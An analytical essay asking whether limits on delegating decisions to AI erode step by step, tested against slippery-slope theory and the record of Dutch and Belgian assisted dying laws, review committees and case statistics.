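# Whether limits on AI decision authority erode step by step: the evidence from assisted dying laws

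## What a slippery slope argument claims and how to test it

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make, such as whether to renew a prescription, refuse an insurance claim or run a command on a computer. The people who permit this usually limit which decisions the system may make. Critics often reply that the limit won't hold. They argue that an institution that accepts the first delegation will widen the permission bit by bit, until machines decide matters that nobody would have handed over at the start. This is a slippery slope argument, which says that people should refuse a first step, acceptable in itself, because it makes a later, unacceptable step more likely.

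AI delegation is too recent to show by itself whether that prediction is right, but assisted dying laws have a longer record. Assisted dying covers euthanasia, in which a clinician ends the patient's life at the patient's request, and assisted suicide, in which the patient performs the final act. Opponents of these laws predicted early on that the limits would erode, and we can now test that prediction against decades of statutes and official statistics. Köneke (2014), in *Trust increases euthanasia acceptance*, ranks the slippery slope argument as the most prominent objection to euthanasia apart from the religious one, and notes that countries that legalised it set up safeguards to prevent a slide. A safeguard is a check that each case must pass, such as a second doctor's opinion.

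Whether assisted dying should be legal is a separate question. A person can favour the widest of these laws and still want to know whether and why its limits moved.

### The logical version and the empirical one

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of a slippery slope argument. *Where do slippery slopes live* (Stancu, 2026) describes a literature in which authors still propose different argument forms and so count different numbers of types. The most important division is between arguments about logic and arguments about cause and effect, and *Slippery Slope Arguments* (Jefferson, 2014) builds its overview of the field around it.

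In the logical version, accepting A commits a person to accepting B, because there is no principled difference between them. Jefferson's example comes from John Keown, a legal scholar who opposes euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to voluntary euthanasia has already judged that the patient would be better off dead. If that judgement is good enough to act on, he argues, it would also justify ending the lives of patients who can no longer say what they want. A defender of voluntary euthanasia has to find a relevant difference between the two kinds of patient, and the obvious candidate is the patient's own request.

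The logical version can also proceed by tiny steps, like the puzzle of the heap (the sorites), in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. It holds that A is acceptable, and that if any case in the series is acceptable, so is the next one, and concludes that B, at the far end, is acceptable too. Jefferson reports widespread agreement that this reasoning fails. The two ends still differ even if the boundary between them is blurred. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that is no argument against having a limit.

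Historical evidence can't settle a dispute of this kind. Keown's claim is about what the principle implies, and whether he is right doesn't depend on how many countries act on that implication.

The empirical version is a forecast, so historical evidence is relevant to it. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, gave the standard account in *Slippery Slopes* (1985). According to a summary by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, the argument depends on the prediction that doing the right thing in the present case will make doing the wrong thing in the feared case more likely. For example, a government with the power to tax incomes could in theory take all of them, but it has no incentive to, so the theoretical possibility alone doesn't support a slippery slope argument. Schauer thought that people widely exaggerate slippery slope claims. The Dutch legal philosopher Wibren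 van der Burg is about as sceptical. His *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2012) concludes that these arguments are not fallacies but seldom fully convince, and that they matter most in institutional settings such as law, where they may shift the burden of proof.

The logical version still matters to the forecast. LaFollette (2005) points out in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that people may slide from one case to the next even when a good distinction separates them. The forecast will come true if future judges, doctors or managers simply treat the two cases as alike.

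The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope broadly. His definition covers every situation in which decision A, which a person might find appealing, materially increases the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. The increase need not make B probable. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, likewise argue that the first step makes the later one more likely, but not inevitable. LaFollette objects that Volokh's definition includes every argument from bad consequences, and would keep the name for cases where A leads to B through a series of small analogous steps. The objection is fair as a point about words, but the broad definition is more useful here because it also covers cases where an earlier concession causes a limit to collapse in one jump.

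Volokh quotes a natural objection to slippery slope arguments from van der Burg's earlier work, that if we as a society are able to stop now, we will be able to stop later. Volokh replies that the "we" who decide later may not be the same people who decide now. Those who like A and dislike B may be outvoted on B by others who never wanted to stop at A.

### How a first step can bring on a later one

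Volokh starts from an imaginary world with no slippery slopes. Voters are well informed, their opinions don't shift, and their preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that people at either extreme prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. In such a world, if B lacks a majority today, it will still lack one after A passes. Volokh's mechanisms are ways that real politics differs from this world.

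The simplest way a first step can lead to a second is by making it cheaper. Suppose a city considers putting cameras on street lamps (A), and some residents fear that face recognition and permanent archives (B) will follow. In Volokh's made-up electorate, 20 per cent want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without the extras, and 60 per cent want the extras too, but 30 per cent of each pro-camera group balk at the price. A direct vote on B gets 42 per cent and fails. A vote on plain cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. A few years later, the cameras have been paid for and B gets the full 60 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. An institution that has paid to connect an AI system to its records so that the system can draft decisions is in a similar position when someone proposes letting it issue them, because the connection is already paid for.

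A demand for equal treatment can lead from one step to the next even if the first step saves no money on the second. Some people accept either no rule or a general rule but object to one that favours a single group. Volokh gives the example of a state that funds only public schools and could offer vouchers either for secular private schools or for all private schools, including religious ones. In his hypothetical electorate, any change needs 55 per cent of the vote, and vouchers for all private schools would get only 50 per cent if proposed first. Vouchers for secular schools pass with 60 per cent. Vouchers for all private schools then also pass with 60 per cent, because a group that wanted no vouchers now thinks it unfair to exclude religious schools. Judges can produce the same result against a legislature's wishes if a constitutional rule on equality forbids the halfway position. Volokh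 names assisted suicide as one area where this can happen.

Changed attitudes are closer to what most people picture as a "slippery slope". Many citizens treat the fact that something is legal as evidence that it is all right, which can be reasonable if they don't have time to study the question. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the government record the phone numbers a person dials without a warrant. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, both sides argued over whether it resembled the phone case, and few asked whether the phone case had been decided correctly. Volokh conjectures that this mechanism is strongest where people have no firm views and the question seems to call for expertise. Much AI delegation fits that description better than assisted dying, about which many people have strong convictions.

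Limits can also erode because people pay little attention to small changes. A ban on one rare type of rifle affects almost nobody, so most gun owners ignore it, and those who protest look like extremists. Reporters lose interest as well, because the sixth small change in a series is hardly news. Together, these changes can add up to one that the public would have fought had it come all at once.

The first step can also shift political power. If a country legalises the sale of marijuana but bans advertising for it, the new legal industry has money, employees and a reason to lobby against the ban. Power can also shift simply because one group shrinks. Volokh imagines a public split evenly between gun owners, 80 per cent of whom oppose a handgun ban, and non-owners, 75 per cent of whom support it. The ban loses, with 52.5 per cent against. If a burdensome training requirement then reduces owners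 to 40 per cent of the public, the ban wins with 53 per cent, even though opinion within each group has not changed.

Momentum, the last on the list, concerns how strong a movement looks rather than how strong it is. Legislators can only guess how much a vote will hurt them politically, and they revise the guess when they see who wins. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, its supporters announced that the gun lobby's hold on Congress was broken and began talking about what to pass next.

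Volokh doesn't know how often such slides happen. He invented nearly all his numbers to show that a slide is possible, and he writes that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". His mechanisms can also help rule slopes out. He considers six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two plausible, both involving lower costs. He adds that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but that one can't be sure registration helped cause it.

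### Drift that nobody votes for

Volokh's examples mostly involve decisions by legislatures or courts. Standards can also slip in an organisation's daily work while its written rules stay the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets were supposed to stay undamaged during flight. When engineers found damage after early flights, they investigated, judged it tolerable and flew again. The shuttle's safe return became a reason to tolerate the next instance of damage, which was sometimes worse. In Vaughan's account, the people involved followed procedure and never decided to lower the standard.

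Opponents of assisted dying describe a similar process among doctors. LaFollette reconstructs their argument without endorsing it: one physician makes a justified exception to the rule against taking a patient's life, others make slightly different exceptions, and the profession's reluctance to kill weakens as the exceptions accumulate. He notes that the doctors at the end of this process are different people from those at the beginning. The argument therefore has to explain how the change passes from one group to the other.

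Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested one mechanism that might produce a slippery slope. They proposed that everyday categories have no sharp edges, so each case people admit near the edge moves it a little. They gave psychology students in Cardiff a fictional dispute in Finland over which areas deserved the status of "Outstanding Natural Beauty", which depended on having an unusually high number of large animal species. The students learned that areas with 114 and 149 species had failed, and that areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. They also learned of one more successful area, which had 194 species for half of the students and 218 for the other half. They then had to decide whether a new area with 179 species qualified.

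Eleven of the fifteen students who had seen 194 accepted let the new area in, compared with none of the fifteen who had seen 218 accepted. The split arose because the new area, at 179, was closer to 194 (15 away) than to the nearest failure (30 away), but further from 218 (39 away). So a precedent moved the students only when it was close to the next case.

Thirty other students read the same facts as a slippery slope argument, in which a housing association warned that accepting the extra area would mean accepting the 179-species one too. They found the warning more convincing when the extra area had 194 species, rating it 4 on average against 2.6. So people found the argument more convincing under the same conditions that had made other people more likely to accept the 179-species area.

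The experiment is small, and it measures likeness with a single number. Jefferson points out that moral cases seldom come with such a number. People disagree about how similar a patient with terminal cancer is to one with a lasting psychiatric illness, and that disagreement makes up most of the dispute. The students also had nothing at stake and no reason to resist the official rulings. The result does establish that a slide can happen without pressure from lobbyists or any change of values, simply because people use accepted cases to judge new ones.

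### What would count as evidence

In another experiment in the same paper, Corner and colleagues asked sixty students to rate arguments on subjects including identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. The students rated arguments higher when the text made the bad outcome seem more probable, and also when the outcome was worse. The researchers conclude that a slippery slope argument can be reasonable, and that its strength depends partly on P(B | A), the probability of the later step B given the first step A.

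For judging whether the first step is to blame, that figure isn't enough. B might have come anyway. The quantity that matters is the difference the first step makes:

P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

In one imaginary country, B has a probability of 0.60 if the country takes the first step and 0.55 if it doesn't. In another, the figures are 0.20 and 0.02. The first step therefore adds 0.05 to the probability of B in the first country and 0.18 in the second. A critic who looked only at outcomes would still see the first country as the clearer slippery slope, because B is three times as likely there once both have taken the step. The first step can also make B less likely. Volokh grants that blocking a modest reform sometimes angers a public that wants something done, which leads to the radical reform.

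On a simple reckoning, the slope is reason enough to refuse A if the amount by which A raises the probability of B, multiplied by the harm of B, exceeds the benefit of A. LaFollette complains that people who make slippery slope arguments rarely state a probability. They say that the first step is wrong, when they have shown at most that it is probably wrong.

Slippery slopes usually have intermediate steps, and people can overestimate or underestimate the chance of reaching the end. Suppose six further steps separate A from B, and each has a probability of 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so B is unlikely even though each step is likely. This result is correct only if each 0.7 is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and if no other route leads to B. For someone who already objects to the fourth step, the relevant probability is 0.24. The 0.12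 is also only P(B | A), so it doesn't show how much A raised the probability of B. If B had a probability of 0.10 without A, then A added 0.02.

The worse mistake is to treat the steps as independent, because the dispute is about whether one step makes the next more likely. Suppose each of six steps, considered by itself, has a probability of 0.3. A sceptic who multiplies these gets 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, and dismisses the slope. But if each step after the first has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones have been taken, the probability of all six is 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.18. That is about 240 times the sceptic's figure, even though each step considered by itself can still have a probability of 0.3.

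Asking people how likely a chain of events is won't supply real values, because their answers vary with their politics. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports fifteen studies, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, in which political conservatives rated slippery slope arguments as more logical than liberals did. The difference held for arguments with no political content, such as one that runs from eating a single cookie to regaining fifteen pounds, and when participants estimated how likely the chain of events was. Trust seems to matter as well. Köneke analysed survey answers from 49,114 people in 44 countries and found markedly more acceptance of euthanasia in countries where people trust one another and the health care system.

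The historical record is also limited as evidence, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without its first assisted dying law. The best substitutes are comparisons with places that never passed such a law, evidence of what doctors were already doing before legalisation, and the reasons judges and legislators gave for later widening the law. If a court widened a law because its existing limits treated like cases unequally, the first law helped cause the expansion. The link is weaker, though not necessarily absent, if a new government widened the law to keep an election promise.

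Comparison between countries is the least reliable of these. The trust that Köneke measured might make a country more willing both to pass a first law and to extend it, so the two steps could occur together without one causing the other. Jefferson, following Schauer, adds that a forecast about one society isn't refuted when a different society fails to slide. A slide in a different society wouldn't confirm the forecast either, and this applies with some force to any inference from assisted dying to AI.

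The test also needs a B that someone named in advance. Köneke observes that almost everyone would put involuntary euthanasia, against a person's wishes or without consent, at the bottom of the slope, and many fear that old or ill people will be pressured to ask to die. People disagree about euthanasia for those who are not terminally ill, those with psychiatric illness, and those who can no longer request it because of dementia. Critics can therefore disagree about whether extending the law to patients who are not dying is the predicted disaster or a tolerable reform.

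Jefferson reports an argument by Thomas Douglas that if later generations will come to accept the feared outcome, this is some evidence that it is acceptable. One precedent is the American preacher, cited by LaFollette, who warned in 1846 that freeing enslaved people would end with Black governors and judges. The forecast was not foolish, but the preacher was wrong to think the outcome would be terrible. Jefferson replies to Douglas that many slippery slope arguments concern opponents with different values getting their way, and their victory does not prove who was right. For checking a prediction, "erosion" is best taken to mean a direction of change, whether that change is good or bad.

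### Five kinds of change, and tightening

"The law got looser" can mean several things, which need different evidence. A change may affect the limit, the safeguards, the oversight or none of these. Oversight means the reporting, auditing and enforcement that show whether people keep to the limit and the safeguards. The table lists five kinds of change that people describe as loosening, followed by tightening in the last row. The examples are simplified.

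| Kind of change | In assisted dying | In delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wider criteria: a change in the written rule admits new kinds of case | Legislators drop the requirement that the patient be close to death | A regulator adds new drugs to the list that an AI system may renew |
| Wider reading: the written rule stays the same, but people apply it to more kinds of case | Doctors come to accept that a condition they once turned away counts as "unbearable suffering" | Staff come to treat as "routine" decisions they once sent to a person |
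| Lighter procedure: someone removes a required check, shortens it or makes it easier to pass | Legislators shorten the waiting period | A company asks for one human approval per session, where it used to ask for one per action |
| Weaker oversight: a check still exists on paper but catches less | A review committee with more files and no more staff reads each one faster | A human reviewer approves the system's outputs almost without reading them |
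| Growth in use: more cases within unchanged limits | More eligible patients ask for assistance | The system handles more decisions of a kind it already had permission to make |
| Tightening: a move in the opposite direction | Legislators add an independent assessment | A company takes a type of decision back from the system |

Growth in use causes the most confusion because the number of cases is the easiest statistic to find and the one campaigners quote. A rise in cases is not in itself erosion, since it can happen because the population ages, more doctors become willing to take part, or more patients hear that the option exists. But growth can lead to erosion. A committee that could study a few hundred files carefully may only skim several thousand, and a practice with many users and providers has more people to support the next extension, which is Volokh's political power mechanism.

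Changes to written criteria and procedures are easy to trace because they have a date and usually a recorded vote or judgment. A wider reading of the same criteria is visible only if somebody publishes what kinds of case doctors approve. Weaker oversight is the hardest to detect because a careless check leaves the same paperwork as a careful one. Either way, the form has its second signature and the log shows that a human clicked "approve". Weaker oversight is also the kind of change most like the one Vaughan described among shuttle engineers. Detecting it requires some measure of how well the check works, such as how often reviewers refuse a case, how long they spend on it, or how many missed errors an auditor finds in the same files.

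A slippery slope argument implies that laws loosen more than they tighten, so the table needs to include both kinds of change. A search for loosening alone would miss any tightening. Legislators can also do both in one bill, by making new patients eligible and requiring a longer assessment for them. Whether the law has become looser then depends on how many patients the new criteria admit and how many the longer assessment excludes.

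## The Netherlands and Belgium: broad laws, read more widely over time

The Netherlands and Belgium both legalised euthanasia in 2002 under laws that were broad from the start and have never required an adult patient to be dying. Few of the cases involving psychiatric illness or dementia needed a change in the law, although critics often cite them as proof that the limits moved. Some of these cases do reflect a change in what doctors are willing to do.

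### What the two laws allow

The Dutch Act, the *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*, sets six criteria of "due care". The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also inform the patient about the prognosis, conclude together with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative, consult an independent doctor who has seen the patient, and carry out the procedure with due medical care. Children can request an assisted death from the age of twelve. Those under sixteen need a parent's agreement, and the doctor must consult the parents of those aged sixteen or seventeen. A doctor may also act on an earlier written request from a patient of sixteen or over who can no longer express a wish.

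How far the Dutch law reaches depends heavily on the word "unbearable". The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check every reported Dutch case, explain in *Euthanasia in the Netherlands* that this is subjective. Patients differ in what they can bear, and the doctor has to be able to see the suffering from the patient's point of view. A limit worded like this can come to cover many more cases without anyone amending it.

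The text of the Act does not limit assistance to patients with somatic (bodily) suffering. The Dutch Supreme Court had already accepted in 1994, in the case of the psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot, that suffering without a physical cause could in principle justify assistance. Den Exter (2025), in *Euthanasia Review Report*, writes that the Act was initially aimed at somatic suffering and that its scope gradually extended, which may fairly describe the patients people had in mind in 2002.

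Belgium's law, in the English version that the blog Philosophical Comment (2014) reproduces, requires that the patient's condition be medically hopeless and that the "physical or mental" suffering be constant, unbearable and impossible to relieve. The cause must be a serious and incurable illness or injury. The patient must make a voluntary, repeated and written request, and an independent doctor must assess it. *Trends in assisted dying among patients with psychiatric disorders and dementia* (Wels and Hamarat, 2025) describes an extra procedure for patients whom the doctor does not expect to die in the foreseeable future. A psychiatrist or a specialist in the patient's condition must also assess the request, and the doctor must wait at least a month before acting on it. Belgium's legislators therefore foresaw requests from patients who weren't dying and set additional requirements for them.

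### How the reviews work

Both countries rely mainly on official bodies that review the file after the patient dies. The independent doctor's assessment is the only outside check before then.

In the Netherlands, the doctor first reports the death to the municipal pathologist, who examines the body and collects the paperwork. *Notification of death by unnatural causes to pathologist*, a guide by the review committees, describes the next steps. Once the public prosecutor has declared no objection to burial or cremation, the file goes to one of five regional committees. A secretary, also a lawyer, reads the file, judges whether it raises questions and drafts a finding. A lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist from the committee then review the draft.

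Committees handle most files without a meeting. According to their annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the secretaries sorted 95.29 per cent of that year's notifications into the group that raises no questions. Members handle these online, and any member can ask to move a file to a meeting, which happened 65 times in 2025. Cases involving psychiatric illness, advanced dementia or a minor, among others, go to a meeting automatically. Committees asked for more information in writing in 18 cases and held interviews in 23. A committee leaning towards a finding against the doctor must first offer an interview, and it circulates its draft to committee members across the country.

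The committees test some of the six criteria more strictly than others. They check for themselves whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted an independent colleague and carried out the procedure properly. The other three criteria, which cover the request, the suffering and the lack of alternatives, decide who qualifies. For these, the Act requires the doctor to be satisfied that they are met, so the committees ask only whether a doctor could reasonably have reached that conviction. In 2025 the committees judged seven cases "not careful", all over safeguards. Five were about how the doctor carried out the procedure. In another, the doctor had sat in on the patient's conversation with the independent colleague, and in the last, no independent psychiatrist had assessed a psychiatric patient. The committees did not rule in any case that the patient's suffering fell short of the legal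 standard.

A finding in the doctor's favour normally closes the case, while a negative one goes to the prosecutors and the health inspectorate. Courts may therefore correct a committee that is too strict, but probably won't correct one that is too generous. The committees also base their guidance for doctors, the Euthanasia Code, on their own earlier decisions. In the *Euthanasia Code 2022* they say it is meant to show doctors in advance how they interpret the criteria. Each accepted case can then become a reference point for the next one, much as an accepted nature area did for the students in Corner and colleagues' experiment.

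Belgium has a single federal commission of sixteen members, eight of them doctors. The doctor must send it a registration form within four working days. Under the 2002 law, members first read a part of the form that names neither patient nor doctor. If they have doubts, a simple majority can vote to open the sealed part with the names and ask the doctor for more information. Sending a case to the prosecutor takes a two-thirds majority.

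### Belgium's changes to the written rules

Belgium has widened its written criteria once, in 2014, when parliament removed the age limit. A child must have what the law calls "the capacity of discernment", which means understanding what the request involves. Wels and Hamarat list three other conditions: the suffering must be physical, death must be near, and the parents must consent. None of these three applies to adults. Supporters of the change argued that suffering doesn't depend on age, which is an example of Volokh's equal-treatment mechanism. They were extending an existing law, so that law probably contributed to the change. The Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counts only seven cases involving children between 2014 and the end of 2025.

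A second change, in 2020, loosened a procedural rule. Written declarations requesting euthanasia in advance used to expire after five years, but new ones remain valid until the person withdraws them. In Belgium such a declaration applies only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious, and doctors rarely act on one. They did so in 19 cases in 2023, nine in 2024 and six in 2025, so the looser rule did not produce a surge.

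### Same criteria, more kinds of patient

Most of the movement in both countries has come from wider readings of criteria that stayed the same.

The clearest Dutch example concerns dementia. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, based on her earlier written request. The request was ambiguous because it seemed to leave the timing to her, and by then she could no longer make a coherent decision. A regional committee found against the doctor and prosecutors charged her, but the district court acquitted her, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. It held that a doctor may act on such a request even if the patient can no longer confirm it, and may interpret an unclear request according to what the patient evidently meant. The committees then revised their guidance.

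The Act had allowed advance requests since 2002, so the court didn't create a new category of patient. But the ruling gave doctors more freedom in applying the provision, which makes it a wider reading of the Act.

The ruling has affected few people. In 2025 the committees reviewed eleven cases in which a patient with advanced dementia could no longer decide. Of the 499 dementia notifications they received that year, 492 involved patients who were still competent to make the request.

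Even so, Dutch dementia cases are rising. There were 427 in 2024, according to the health ministry's briefing note *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Psychiatric cases rose from 138 in 2023 to 219 in 2024, then fell to 174 in 2025. Among psychiatric patients under thirty, cases fell from 30 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. The committees decline to speculate about the causes.

Old age is a harder test of the limit because the complaints are so common. Some patients have a combination of failing sight and hearing, worn joints, brittle bones and poor balance, but no single grave illness. Kraak-Steenken, Renckens and colleagues (2024), in *Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide in People With an Accumulation of Health Problems*, report that cases in this category rose from 183 in 2015 to 379 in 2022. By 2025 there were 475. The researchers also surveyed Dutch doctors, 123 of whom described the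 latest such request they had received. They granted 45 per cent of these requests. For more than two-thirds of all the requests, they had expected the patient to live for over a year.

The same survey shows that doctors can be stricter than the law. Only 55 per cent of doctors could imagine granting a request of this kind, compared with 82 per cent for euthanasia in general. A few of those who refused wrongly believed that the patient had to have a life-threatening condition. Part of the rise may therefore come from doctors learning what the Act has always allowed.

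Patients whose own doctor refuses can also turn to the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, which takes requests that other doctors find too complicated or won't grant on principle. Its doctors handled 14 per cent of all Dutch cases in 2025 but 55 per cent of the psychiatric ones. A limit that depends on each doctor's judgement is weaker if patients can look for a more willing doctor, although the Centre's doctors must meet the same six criteria.

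The Dutch requirement that suffering have a medical basis has held so far. The courts affirmed it in the case of Edward Brongersma, a former senator who was "tired of living". Campaigners have since tried to change the law for older people who regard their lives as "completed". In 2016 a government-appointed committee led by the sociologist Paul Schnabel advised that the existing Act was adequate. Pia Dijkstra, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, nevertheless introduced a bill in 2020 that would require no medical ground for people aged 75 and over. The bill had not become law as of June 2026.

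Yet the line is less clear than the ruling suggests. In Kraak-Steenken and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent of the patients whose requests doctors granted gave being tired of living as one of their main reasons. They qualified because they also had medical complaints that doctors accepted as the ground for their suffering. In one annual report of the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, their then chair, Jeroen Recourt, wrote that views on patient autonomy had changed over 25 years and that the Act "provides scope for this development". The committees present this as a strength of the law, but a critic could cite the same passage as an admission that the limit changes as opinion changes.

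### What the growing numbers show

Dutch doctors reported 1,933 cases of assisted dying in 2005 and 10,341 in 2025. The health minister, Sophie Hermans, put the 2025 figure at 5.97 per cent of all deaths in *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). In Belgium, reported cases rose from 236 in 2003 to 4,486 in 2025, when they made up 4 per cent of deaths. Populations have aged, so we need to know how much of the rise remains after adjusting for age.

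Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, analysed the federal commission's records of all 33,647 reported cases. They fitted one version of a statistical model to the number of cases and another to the number of cases relative to the population of the same age, sex and region. Adjusted for those characteristics, cases rose by about 7 per cent a year in the first version and 5 per cent in the second. They conclude that demographic change explains between a quarter and a third of the increase in reported cases.

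Demographic change therefore explains less than half of the increase. That share is a rough estimate, because the reported total grew by about 14 per cent a year on average, much faster than either version of the model implies. Wels and Hamarat attribute much of the early growth to doctors and patients getting used to a new law, and note that the rise slowed after 2015. It has since sped up again. The commission's figures imply increases of about 15 per cent in 2023, 17 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025.

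If the limits were eroding, we might expect the mix of patients to change as well. The two Belgian studies disagree on whether it has, although they use the same records. In the first, psychiatric cases grew more slowly than cancer cases, and dementia cases grew no faster than cancer cases. In the second, Wels and Hamarat switched to a model better suited to data with many zeros and small counts. This time psychiatric cases grew at about the same rate as other cases, while the rate for dementia grew about 4 per cent a year faster than for other conditions. They warn that results from such small numbers can depend on the model. There were only 41 dementia cases in 2023, and the commission's percentages for 2025 imply about 76.

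There was a larger rise in the share of patients who were not close to death, from 14.4 per cent of Belgian cases in 2020 and 2021 to 24.9 per cent (1,117 cases) in 2025. The commission links the latest increase mainly to patients with several conditions at once. Cancer accounted for 65 per cent of cases between 2002 and 2023 but just under half in 2025. All these patients could have qualified in 2002, but the typical patient then was dying of cancer, and many who use the law now are not dying. The registry studies end too early to capture most of this change.

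In *Assisted Dying and the Slippery Slope Argument*, a commentary on the first study, the Belgian end-of-life care researcher Deliens interprets the study as showing no slippery slope. He adds that highly educated people request euthanasia most often, and that doctors grant requests from people aged eighty and over less often than those from younger people. He also cites a comparison of 184,695 assisted deaths in 20 jurisdictions, which found remarkably similar relative rates for different diseases despite different eligibility rules. This suggests that illness drives demand more than the wording of the law does.

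This is good evidence against the fear that doctors are steering poor or vulnerable people towards death, but weaker evidence on erosion in general. Deliens takes the slippery slope argument to predict an "inevitable and undesirable expansion", and his evidence does not refute the weaker forecast that expansion is merely more likely. Wels and Hamarat also conclude that Belgian safeguards appear effective, but their data can't establish that. The records contain only cases that doctors chose to report, as the doctors described them, and nothing about patients' income or education.

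### Whether the checks still catch anything

The Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees reported nine breaches in 2,667 completed reviews for 2010, or about one in 300. For 2021 they reported seven among 7,666 notifications, or about one in 1,100. In 2025, when they worked through a backlog and reviewed roughly 11,250 cases, they again found seven, or about one in 1,600. At the 2010 rate, they would have found 38 in 2025.

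The rate may have fallen because doctors have learned the rules. Almost all of them now consult a colleague with special training, and the committees publish detailed guidance. But the workload has also grown. In their report on 2011, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees called the time they took to handle notifications "unacceptably long", and they began sorting files in response. Fifty-four members now share the work, with three to a case, which comes to about 570 files each per year. During a staff shortage that began in 2024, the secretariat cancelled all committee meetings for two months to concentrate on sorting. The falling rate fits better conduct by doctors and weaker oversight equally well. A blind second reading of a sample of old files could help distinguish the two explanations.

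The committees have also become stricter in some ways. Since July 2025 they have applied a stricter standard to how doctors carry out the procedure. They have also pressed independent doctors to speak with patients alone, after noticing that many did not. Cases from freelance doctors not attached to the Expertise Centre now automatically go to a full meeting.

Critics of the Belgian commission have a stronger case. Casteur and Mortier (2013), in *Is the Belgian Euthanasia Control and Evaluation Commission a Sham?*, argue that it has only an administrative function and no oversight function. Their article first appeared in a Belgian medical newspaper, and the director of the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, a campaign group, republished it. The European Institute of Bioethics, a Brussels organisation critical of euthanasia, made similar complaints after the law's first decade. According to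 the bioethics news site BioEdge, the institute found that the commission had referred none of about 5,500 cases to the authorities, and that nearly half of its members had ties to a right-to-die association. The commission made its first referral in 2015 and made none in 2025. The absence of referrals in 2025 isn't damning by itself, since the Dutch rate of negative findings would have produced only about three in Belgium.

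The unreported cases are a more serious problem, and a commission that relies on doctors' reports cannot find them. In 2010, Tinne Smets and colleagues used an anonymous survey of doctors in Flanders to estimate that doctors had reported only about half of the euthanasia cases there in 2007. The unreported cases were less likely to have involved a second doctor.

In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights examined the commission's independence. Tom Mortier, co-author of the 2013 article, brought the case after his mother, who had suffered from depression for decades, died by euthanasia in 2012. He learned of her death the next day. The doctor who performed the euthanasia co-chaired the commission that later approved it. Because members reviewed files anonymously, the commission expected a member involved in a case to stay silent rather than withdraw. The Court found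 a violation of the right to life because this review lacked independence and the criminal investigation had taken too long. It rejected Mortier's complaint about the law itself and found no violation in how the euthanasia was carried out.

The ruling shows the critics were right about oversight, but it isn't evidence of erosion, because the flaw was in the commission's design from the beginning. Outsiders now have less reason to trust the commission's assurance that doctors keep to the limits.

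### Life-ending without a request

Opponents warned most about doctors ending the lives of patients who had not asked for it. Anonymous surveys can measure this, unlike official reports. Researchers including Agnes van der Heide in the Netherlands and Kenneth Chambaere in Flanders sampled death certificates and asked the doctors who had signed them what they had done and intended. The table gives the share of all deaths in which a doctor had intentionally hastened death without the patient's explicit request.

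| | Before the 2002 law took effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.8% (1990), 0.7% (1995), 0.7% (2001) | 0.4% (2005), 0.2% (2010), 0.3% (2015) |
| Flanders | 3.2% (1998), 1.5% (2001) | 1.8% (2007), 1.7% (2013) |

In *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2007), the legal scholar Penney Lewis explains what such figures can prove. She writes that the slippery slope argument counts against legalisation only if legalisation causes the slide to non-voluntary euthanasia, and only if that slide is more likely in places that have legalised than in places that haven't.

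By that standard, the surveys lend little support to opponents' case. The Dutch surveys have no true "before" period, because courts had been excusing doctors who performed euthanasia since the 1980s. Flanders has one, and the rate there was higher before the law than after it. But supporters can't credit the law with the improvement, since the steep fall came between 1998 and 2001, before the law existed. In Australia, a similar survey put the rate at 3.5 per cent in the mid-1990s, when euthanasia was illegal. Comparisons between countries are shaky, but these figures count against the claim that a ban prevents the practice.

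Dutch policy on young children gives the critics better evidence. A child under twelve can't make a legally valid request, so ending such a child's life falls outside the 2002 Act. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Annual report 2004* confirms that cases without an explicit request go directly to the public prosecutor instead of the committees. Doctors have relied on the defence of necessity, which excuses breaking the law to fulfil a weightier duty. In the mid-1990s, courts accepted this defence in two cases involving severely ill newborns. Paediatricians in Groningen then wrote a protocol, and in 2007 the government set up an expert committee to advise prosecutors on such cases.

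That left a gap between the ages of one and twelve, which the government closed in 2024. Angelus News, a Catholic outlet, reports that the new rules cover terminally ill children who are suffering unbearably and have no reasonable alternative in treatment or palliative care. The change widened the criteria, and it concerns patients who cannot consent. The existing permissions on either side made the gap look arbitrary, which again fits the equal-treatment mechanism. The 2002 Act created one of those permissions, but the other grew out of earlier court rulings, so the Act is at most part of the cause.

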